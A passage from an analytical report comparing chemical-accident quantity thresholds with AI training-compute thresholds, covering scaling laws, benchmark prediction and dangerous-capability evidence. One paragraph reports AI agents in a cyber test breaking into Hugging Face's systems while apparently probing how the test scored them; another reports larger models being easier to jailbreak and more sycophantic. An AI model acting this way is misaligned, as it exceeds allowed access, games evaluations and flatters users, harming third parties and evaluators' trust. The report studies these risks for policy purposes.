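where M is the molecular weight and T is the boiling point in degrees Celsius.

Chlorine is a gas, and its C is about 0.074 grams per cubic metre, so its ranking factor is 0.074. Methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, is a liquid that boils at 39 °C. Its C is 0.047, which makes it somewhat more poisonous than chlorine by this measure. But its V is only 0.077, and dividing C by V gives a ranking factor of 0.61.

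The agency then sorted the substances into bands:

| Ranking factor | Threshold (lb) | Threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,500 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5,000 | 2.27 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 | 6.8 |
| 10 or more | 20,000 | 9.1 |

Chlorine falls in the 1.13-tonne band and methyl isocyanate in the 4.5-tonne band. The agency used physics and toxicology only to rank the substances. The lowest threshold, 500 lb, is roughly what a large drum holds, and the highest is a typical handling quantity that the agency judged would still protect the public. From the bottom band to the top, the ranking factor rises at least a thousandfold but the threshold rises only about fortyfold. A threshold quantity of a top-band substance is therefore much less dangerous than a threshold quantity of a bottom-band one.

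The agency also reviewed the results by hand and moved some substances because they react easily or pass quickly through the skin, or because of how companies use them. It had rejected the dispersion model as an alternative because the assumed weather and terrain could change its results a hundredfold. It declined to adjust thresholds for population density or safety equipment at each site because companies use chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia in too many different settings.

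The agency treated flammable substances much more simply, giving all 62 on its list the same threshold of 10,000 lb. It considered an explosion unlikely in a cloud smaller than that, and calculated that a cloud of that mass could kill people 100 metres away if it detonated. It considered the threshold cautious because not all of a spill ends up in the cloud. A single threshold was also easier to administer.

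### Advice to the European Commission

The Commission started from the first Seveso directive, of 1982, which relied mostly on a list of about 180 named substances. V. C. Marshall, a safety engineer at the University of Bradford, used five examples in *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (1982) to argue that the directive's quantities for poisons were "highly anomalous". In his view, they neglected the energy available to disperse a poison. A drum of toxic powder may contain enough to kill everyone in a city, but most of it will stay in or near the drum unless something throws it into the air. He proposed controlling only poisons in pressurised systems, with a threshold of typically 100 million lethal doses and a lower one for poisons that persist in the environment.

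The Commission later hired Marshall to review the directive's lists, and he reported in 1985. Bello and colleagues at an Italian consultancy followed with a second study in 1989. *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria* (Wood, 2009) is the fullest account of what happened to their advice. Wood worked at the Commission's research centre.

Marshall defined a threshold as the mass at which a substance first has the potential to cause a major accident. He warned that no single figure can express that potential. His method combined accident records with measures of severity, while Bello and colleagues calculated the consequences first and then checked them against the records. According to Wood, most of the thresholds for categories of flammable and explosive substances trace back to Marshall's recommendations.

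Neither method worked well for broad categories of poisons. Bello and colleagues pointed out that the mass needed for a major accident depends on the substance's density and other properties, the weather, and the roughness of the ground. An analyst can model this for chlorine on a particular site, but it is much harder to do for a category that may include gases, liquids and pesticide powders, some of which people breathe in and some of which they absorb through the skin.

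Wood found no clear explanation for the thresholds that the Commission eventually set for its "toxic" and "very toxic" categories. She thinks it plausible that experts chose cautious figures with several important substances in mind, perhaps influenced by past accidents or by the smallest containers in common use. She calls the category thresholds "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential". Hardly anyone had developed the models further when she wrote, 20 years after the second study.

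Categories can also set very different thresholds for liquids that would burn in much the same way. Wood gives the example of pentane, a liquid whose boiling point is 35 °C in some tests and 36 °C in others. Under the rules at the time, a liquid that boiled at 35 °C could be "extremely flammable", with a lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes, while one that boiled at 36 °C was "highly flammable", with a threshold of 5,000 tonnes.

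### Bargaining over the list

The second Seveso directive (1996) relied mainly on categories but kept a shorter list of named substances whose thresholds differ from those of their category. Unusually, an official account, Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, explains why the legislators chose each of these thresholds and what it would have been under the general rules. The table shows some of the entries, with lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds in tonnes.

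| Substance | Category threshold | 1996 threshold | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 50 / 200 | 10 / 25 | Wide use and accident history |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 10 / 50 | 50 / 200 | To avoid covering too many sites |
| Petrol | 10 / 50 | 5,000 / 50,000 | Number of sites covered |
| Methanol | 50 / 200 | 500 / 5,000 | Compromise between its toxic and flammable categories |
| Ethylene oxide | 10 / 50 | 5 / 50 | Political |
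| Phosgene | 5 / 20 | 0.3 / 0.75 | Very high toxicity, and political |
| Methyl isocyanate | 10 / 50 | 0.15 (upper tier only) | The Bhopal accident |

The evidence is strongest for chlorine, which was involved in 11% of the accidents in the Commission's database up to 1993. This justifies a stricter threshold than the one for its category, but does not explain why it should be 10 tonnes rather than 5 or 20. Legislators took both of chlorine's thresholds, 10 and 25 tonnes, from the 1982 directive.

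The legislators did not apply the same reasoning to liquefied petroleum gas. Smeder reports that it and similar light hydrocarbons featured in 16% of the accidents, a larger share than chlorine's, yet the legislators raised its threshold. The larger share doesn't necessarily mean a higher accident rate, because far more sites may handle petroleum gas than chlorine. But the recorded reasons for raising the threshold are economic. The Commission first proposed the higher threshold to limit the number of sites covered. It then extended this threshold to other liquefied flammable gases, because companies using them would otherwise have faced unfair competition.

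The negotiators set methanol's lower threshold at 500 tonnes, a compromise between two defensible answers. Methanol is officially classified as toxic, which would have put the threshold at 50 tonnes. However, it is poisonous mainly when swallowed, which is unlikely to happen when a tank bursts. Treating it as a flammable liquid would have given 5,000 tonnes.

The switch from named substances to categories also changed thresholds by large factors, although the chemicals were the same. Smeder lists the old and new figures in *Seveso Directive Annex III substances in the Seveso II Directive*. Nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous liquid, went from 0.01 to 20 tonnes, and many pesticides went from 0.1 to 20 tonnes. Marshall's argument about dispersal suggests that the higher figures may well make more sense for a powder in bags, and that the old ones were perhaps too strict. But the two thresholds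 for nickel carbonyl differ by a factor of 2,000, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to its hazard.

The differences between substances are even larger. The European Union's current law, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), sets the upper-tier threshold at 0.15 tonnes for methyl isocyanate and 25,000 tonnes for petrol, which is about 167,000 times as much. The inventories of two petrol depots are unlikely to differ by anything close to that, so a regulator learns far more from knowing the substance than from knowing the tonnage.

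But some of this range reflects history and politics. The directive's upper-tier threshold for chlorine is 167 times higher than that for methyl isocyanate. Under the EPA's method, the threshold for methyl isocyanate is instead four times higher than chlorine's, because the formula takes into account that methyl isocyanate is a liquid and evaporates slowly.

In December 1984, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, and started a reaction that heated the contents until they boiled. About 40 tonnes escaped, mostly as vapour, and killed several thousand people in the surrounding city. The European threshold for methyl isocyanate reflects that accident and is probably too low relative to chlorine's, which is 167 times higher. By the EPA's measure of toxicity, methyl isocyanate is only 1.6 times as poisonous as chlorine. Smeder's figures for rats suggest a larger factor,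 perhaps 20 to 35, but that is still well short of 167.

Officials have been fairly open about how the thresholds were chosen. Smeder notes that a threshold is not necessarily the smallest amount that could cause a major accident, and that one aim was to cover a reasonable number of sites. The criteria covered about 8,500 sites when Wood wrote. She defends the approach because general categories treat every country and industry alike and can include a dangerous substance before it causes an accident. Her defence is reasonable if the thresholds are used to screen sites, but it would be much less convincing if they were used to limit quantities.

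### Deaths and tonnes

In about 15 releases of liquefied toxic gas, mostly chlorine and ammonia, Wilson could not relate the number of casualties to the quantity released. Each release had killed four or more people or involved the failure of a whole tank. He could not relate casualties to the rate of release either, which he expected to matter more than quantity. One might expect larger releases to kill more people if inventory predicts harm.

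He put this down partly to luck with the wind, which had sometimes carried the gas over thinly populated land, and partly to differences in how people evacuated. A simple formula shows how much these can matter:

deaths ≈ area of the cloud × people per unit of area × fraction of them who die

Ten times the chlorine covers roughly ten times the area if the tank empties in the same time. Wilson notes that population density can range from zero to many thousands of people per hectare and changes with the time of day. A cloud over a district with 100 people per hectare would expose 200 times as many people as one over the same area of farmland with one person per two hectares. A toxic cloud is also long and narrow, so the same release may hit a town or miss it depending on the wind.

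The fraction who die also varies. HSE notes that wind may disperse a cloud within minutes, but that in some weather people could be exposed for hours. Under Britain's dose formula for chlorine, three hours at a constant concentration gives 18 times the dose of ten minutes. People who close their windows or walk out of the cloud receive much less.

Wilson's failure to find a pattern is not strong evidence that none exists, because his list was short and consisted mainly of accidents that had killed several people. Leaving out releases that harmed nobody, large or small, tends to hide any relationship between quantity and deaths. He also complained that companies rarely reported near misses. His list does show that quantity explains little of the difference between one deadly gas release and another.

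In the 1970s, Marshall proposed comparing substances by their mortality index, the number of deaths divided by the tonnes of material involved. According to the United Nations' *Risk Assessment for Industrial Accident Prevention* (2024), the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut killed about 300 people, and the warehouse held about 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate. That gives an index of roughly 0.1. The index was around 100 for Bhopal and zero for Buncefield, where nobody died.

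An index averaged over many accidents can help rank substances, but multiplying it by a site's inventory would be a mistake. In an evenly populated area, ten times the explosive kills only about 4.6 times as many people, so the index falls by more than half. An index based on small explosions will therefore overestimate the deaths from a large one. The Buncefield figure would also have been different if the explosion had happened on a weekday afternoon, when people were in the nearby offices.

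Larger data sets have become available since Wilson wrote. From 1999, the EPA required companies holding chemicals above its thresholds to file their inventories, worst-case calculations and accidents from the previous five years. In two 2003 papers, Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues analysed filings from about 15,000 American facilities and found that those with more hazardous inventories, measured by the number of listed chemicals and by how far each exceeded its threshold, tended to report more accidents.

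That is better evidence than Wilson's short list, because it includes facilities where nothing went wrong. However, it mostly concerns how *often* accidents happen. A site with more chemicals usually has more pipes, valves and deliveries that can fail, which is a different mechanism from a bigger tank making a bigger cloud. The filings also come only from facilities above the thresholds. Without accident counts from facilities below them, the filings cannot show whether the thresholds are in the right place.

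### Accidents outside the list

A regulator can set thresholds only for the substances it has thought of. Some chemicals are fairly harmless in storage but decompose or react violently if they overheat or come into contact with the wrong material. In 1998, such a reaction got out of control at a Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey, and injured nine workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, then studied the problem across American industry.

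The CSB published the results in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), and the trade magazine ISHN summarized the main figures in *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. The board found 167 serious incidents between 1980 and 2001, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people. Nearly 50 incidents affected the public. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither the EPA's rules nor the equivalent workplace rules covered. The true numbers are almost certainly higher because reporting was poor, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Votes 5-0 to Recommend New OSHA, EPA*.

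One of the missing chemicals was hydroxylamine. The CSB's *Incident Data* (2003) describes a 1999 explosion at a Concept Sciences plant near Allentown, Pennsylvania, which killed a member of the public and damaged nearby businesses. The EPA's rule did not apply to hydroxylamine in any quantity, so a lower threshold would have made no difference.

The board concluded that lists of chemicals are an inadequate way to regulate reactive hazards, since the danger comes from combinations of chemicals and the conditions in a particular process. The board selected reactive incidents, the kind that a list of substances is most likely to miss, so "more than half" is not the failure rate of chemical thresholds in general. Its study does not measure how well the lists work for chlorine leaks or propane tank fires.

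The Seveso accident belongs to this group. On 10 July 1976, pressure burst a safety disc on a reactor that was making trichlorophenol, an ingredient of weedkillers and disinfectants. A cloud of vapour, droplets and dust settled on the surrounding area. Wilson recounts that the effects were soon much worse than people had first expected from the caustic soda and trichlorophenol in the cloud, because the overheated mixture had also produced a large amount of TCDD, the most toxic of the dioxins. Many animals died, and people developed chloracne, a severe skin disease. Nearly four years later, some 100 hectares were still uninhabitable.

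No register of the plant's stocks would have listed dioxin as a major hazard. Earlier accidents in trichlorophenol production had released dioxin and even killed people, but always inside the factory building. Other processes may form poisons that nobody has noticed yet. Wilson thought it would be difficult even to identify all the chemicals in a complex reaction mixture, and "daunting" to test them all for toxicity. The current directive does count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form when a process goes out of control, but the count would still omit any that nobody predicted.

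The quantity of dioxin was a reasonable guide to the damage at Seveso. Smeder estimates that about 2.5 kilograms were released, although other estimates differ widely. The release made 100 hectares (one square kilometre) uninhabitable. Wilson's damage zone for persistent poisons was one square kilometre of land that people could not live on for a year, so a legal threshold of one kilogram is about right by his standard. That threshold would have covered the hazard if anyone had known to apply it.

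### Reach and casualties

Inventory predicts how far harm could reach much better than it predicts how many people an accident will kill. Wilson was trying to predict only reach, and he warned that sites can safely handle quantities far above his thresholds, while much smaller quantities could cause a major accident in unfavourable circumstances. To estimate deaths, a planner also needs to know where people live, roughly what the wind will be and how likely the tank is to fail. The Seveso safety report is meant to supply this kind of information for sites that reach the threshold.

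A moderate error in a threshold also produces a smaller error in predicted reach. The largest disagreement between Wilson and the British draft is a factor of five. If a threshold is wrong by that much, the error in distance is a factor of 1.7 if the reach of an explosion grows with the cube root of mass, and 2.2 for a toxic cloud whose reach grows with the square root. Changing the assumed weather can alter the predicted distance by more than that.

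The same cube-root arithmetic does not justify the larger adjustments. The upper-tier threshold for petrol is now 500 times what it would have been in the strictest flammable category, which is still a factor of eight in distance. The arithmetic also does not apply to a substance like hydroxylamine, which had no threshold at all.

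## How closely does a model's general capability follow its training compute?

No theory relates training compute to what an AI model can do in the way that physics relates the mass of a chemical to the reach of an accident, so researchers fit curves to data from existing models. One curve relates compute to how well a model predicts text, and another relates text prediction to scores on tests of useful ability. The first curve fits the data much more closely than the second.

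### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.96 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

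Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law of the model's size, the amount of data and the compute, with some of the trends continuing over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the equation that most later work uses:

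L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

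Training compute, C, enters through the earlier approximation, C = 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out that the best size is

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and D is then C/(6N).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute has the following effect:

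| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters, N | 96 billion | 312 billion |
| Best number of tokens, D | 1.7 trillion | 5.3 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.0731 | 0.0485 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.0695 | 0.0461 |
| Total loss, L | 1.960 | 1.912 |

The total loss falls by only 2.4% because most of it is E, which no amount of training can remove. The removable part falls by about a third, from 0.143 to 0.095. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14.1% to 14.8%, and the formula's maximum is 16.2%.

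Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their equation by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the equation, their losses differ by only about 0.026. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

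Gopher's developers had followed the advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team using the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been, and partly to its reliance on very small models.

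The 2022 work also contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of its data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the fitted equation did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate. The corrected constants imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, rather than the 70 or so implied by the original constants. The correction hardly changes the effect of compute. A tenfold increase reduces the removable loss by 34% with the corrected constants, compared with 30% with the original ones.

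The equation is still less certain than a law of physics. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work. The example above is also an extrapolation, because the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, a twentieth of the best size for 10^25 FLOP.

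Many developers now deliberately depart from the best ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the formula holds that far from the ratios in the original data, a model of the best size could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of that compute. A poor split between size and data can only make a model weaker than expected for its compute, so it produces false positives, not false negatives, for a threshold based on well-proportioned models.

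### From prediction error to test scores

Researchers measure useful ability with *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. On a hard benchmark, weak models do no better than guessing, but scores climb steeply for stronger models and then level off near 100%. The same fall in loss can therefore add 20 points to one benchmark score and nothing to another.

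David Owen found in 2024 that benchmark performance was moderately predictable from compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed about 100 public models. They found that model families (sets of models that a developer trains in the same way at several sizes) differed greatly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. But a few underlying factors explained much of the variation in scores, and within some families these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

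Scores on individual tasks are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, the score got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and showed three whose trends looked different in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's scores improved cleanly with scale while the other's went up and down. The second group offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. Even the ranking of two training datasets could reverse, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

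These results come from small models. The group whose CommonsenseQA scores improved cleanly used models with at most a billion parameters, and models of that size often score close to chance. Irregular scores among small models show that a smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in any particular ability, but they don't show that scores are equally irregular at 10^25 FLOP.

The relationship is closer when models share the same training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which loss matched capability across changes in model size, design and training settings, provided every model learned from the same text. Competing developers train on different text, so this condition rarely holds for the models a regulator has to compare.

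A simple plot of scores against compute still shows a clear trend. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports results on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, each tenfold increase added about 17 points, but with much more scatter. Both slopes probably overstate the effect of compute alone, because newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute.

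*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It covers several thousand models with openly available parameters, most of which had received further training after their main run. For each level of compute in the main run, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. This upper limit followed a smooth S-shaped curve as compute increased. At 10^24 FLOP, it was about 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5. For most tests, a curve fitted to older models also fit newer ones, but in mathematics newer models kept raising the limit.

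Compute was a poorer guide to how a model scored straight after its main training run. When Zhang and colleagues ranked these base models from least to most compute, a model scored lower than the one before it in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the test. The figure would be about half if compute had no effect, and adjacent models may differ only slightly in compute. For the upper limit after further training, the figure was only 5% or 6%. Compute is therefore a better guide to what skilled developers could get out of a model than to what a particular model can do. Knowing what developers could achieve is arguably more useful to a regulator, since somebody else may improve a model after its release.

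The team also found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores on six benchmarks, but only the first clearly rose with compute. More compute seems to improve one broad kind of ability, while the remaining differences between models have other causes.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can compare models over several years, because scores soon approach 100%. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and assumed that a model's score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They then found the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models. They did not use training compute in this calculation, so the method does not assume any relationship between compute and capability.

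They did find one. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here b is the quality of the training method. To separate it from compute, the team estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models trained by the same method. The results were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units (0.168 × 2.30).

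Epoch AI publishes these values as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Ten times the compute adds roughly 9 points, or 7 to 11 depending on the Llama generation. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, through both more compute and better methods.

Index points have no natural meaning, but Ho and colleagues also related them to a measure that does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a person if the model completes such tasks half the time. The tasks mainly involve software. The team found that the horizon was proportional to e^(3.69 × capability), and this accounted for 85% of the variation in its logarithm. Combining the two equations gives

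time horizon ∝ C^(0.168 × 3.69) = C^0.62

In the formula H = k × Q^b, b would be about 0.6, so ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks about four times as long. Across the three Llama generations, this multiple ranges from roughly 3 to 5.5. The estimate is rough because it combines two fits based on different models.

The scatter around the trend is large, even among models released at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, while Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On the Llama slope, GPT-4.5 should have scored at least 0.2 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it scored 0.13 lower (2.09 versus 2.22).

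The shortfall of about 0.33 units matches the expected effect of a sevenfold difference in compute. It arose partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through problems at length before answering and GPT-4.5 did not. This pair also stands out, so it probably overstates the typical scatter. Measurement error also contributes. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for several leading models are about 3 to 5 points wide, equivalent to a roughly two- to fourfold difference in compute.

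### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models had typically used about 100 times more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP if that trend had continued. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Its capability was still 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5's, a gain that would take about 28 times the compute on the Llama slope.

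Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, which until 2024 used only a small fraction of most developers' compute. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could match earlier performance with a main run one-tenth the size. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million instead.

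OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while competitors were ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than an existing, smaller Anthropic model.

The comparison covers only the compute for the final model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. A legal threshold that counts only the compute behind the finished model would miss that increase.

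### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker sees such cases as part of a general pattern. In a 2024 paper she questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might soon become obsolete. According to Zhang and colleagues, she argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between scale and capability is becoming less predictable and that bigger models are not reliably better on open benchmarks.

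Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of models above 13 billion parameters with the best score any smaller model had reached by the same date. The larger models' advantage depended on the subject. By the end of the period, a 13-billion-parameter model could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5, which left larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on factual knowledge, a model of that size could reach only about 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A small model probably has less capacity to store facts, whatever its training method.

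This test measures size by parameter count, though, and smaller models don't always use less training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters but used more than twice as much compute. So if Llama 3 8B outperforms GPT-3, that isn't evidence against using compute as a proxy for capability.

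Heim and Koessler and others claim a direct link between compute and capability only for a given method, so the usual reply to Hooker is that a fair comparison should hold the method constant. Meta provided a natural test in 2024, when it released eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters within eight months. tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute, then predicted how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better, which suggests that its extra compute had the expected effect and that its rivals overtook it by improving in other ways.

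This reply shows that compute strongly affects capability, and Hooker's examples do not disprove that. But a regulator has to compare models from many developers, who use different data and methods, and the pair from February 2025 shows how much such models can differ.

### Missing compute figures

Most of this evidence comes from models whose developers publish their size and training data. Leading companies rarely do so for their closed models, which customers can use but not download. Denain had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and many other top models for lack of compute estimates. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Zhang and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits closed models' GPQA Diamond scores, but they could include only models with known compute.

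Even the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 relies on outside estimates, and Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no known public estimate of training compute for it or for the other closed frontier models of 2026.

Public data are therefore scarcest for the models that compute thresholds are mainly meant to cover. The slope of 0.168 comes from three generations of Llama models from 2023 and 2024, before most developers adopted the new reasoning methods. Ten times the compute may add more or less capability to a model trained in 2026 than it did for those Llama models.

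## Does dangerous capability follow training compute?

Training compute predicts a model's general capability fairly well when developers use similar methods, but it is likely to predict harm much less well, and lawmakers set compute thresholds because they are worried about harm. A threshold might be meant to track general capability, harm, or either of two steps between them: the model's dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the help it gives a real attacker.

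A model that programs well will probably also be good at finding flaws in other people's programs, though that depends on what its training data included. The model may refuse to help a criminal, or the developer may sell full access only to vetted customers. The criminal also needs software that lets the model run commands and read the results, and enough money to keep it running. If he is already an expert, the model may add little. Even if he gets into a network, the defenders may shut him out before he does any damage.

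A model's own tendencies can also lead to harm without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Equally skilled agents with different tendencies might have stayed within the test.

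*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk". The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) were divided over the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

### Knowledge that could help build weapons

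In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely hazardous knowledge follows general capability and compute. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks and compared these scores with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that tests knowledge an attacker could use. They had compute figures or estimates for 21 of the models.

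The table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 means two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because they score a model higher for knowing less.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
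| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are high compared with those among the general benchmarks, which averaged only about 0.68. Compute therefore predicted a model's knowledge of dangerous biology better than one general test typically predicted another.

But the models varied enormously in size. Ren and colleagues' examples include models with 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and almost any test of knowledge would put those two in the right order. A regulator has to distinguish between models near the threshold, whose compute may differ by a factor of only two or three. A high correlation across the whole range doesn't show that compute can separate those models. The test also measures what a model knows, which is easier to check than whether it can guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

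The study dates from 2024, and there is no known replication with 2026 models. Replicating it would be difficult because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute.

The same study suggests that safeguards do not improve with compute as knowledge does. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlation between compute and resistance to these attacks ranged from −0.09 to −0.23, so models trained with more compute were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. They were also clearly more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them (a correlation of 0.67), but the correlation was only about 0.32 for a measure of harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games.

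### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's narrow tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon as METR does, but for an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

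AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February 2026 estimate that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models that AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend.

Cyber capability seems to have risen along with general capability. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks, close to its own figure for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

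AISI plots its results against release dates and does not give the training compute of any model it tested. Its results therefore cannot show how much of the trend is due to compute and how much is due to better methods and more post-training.

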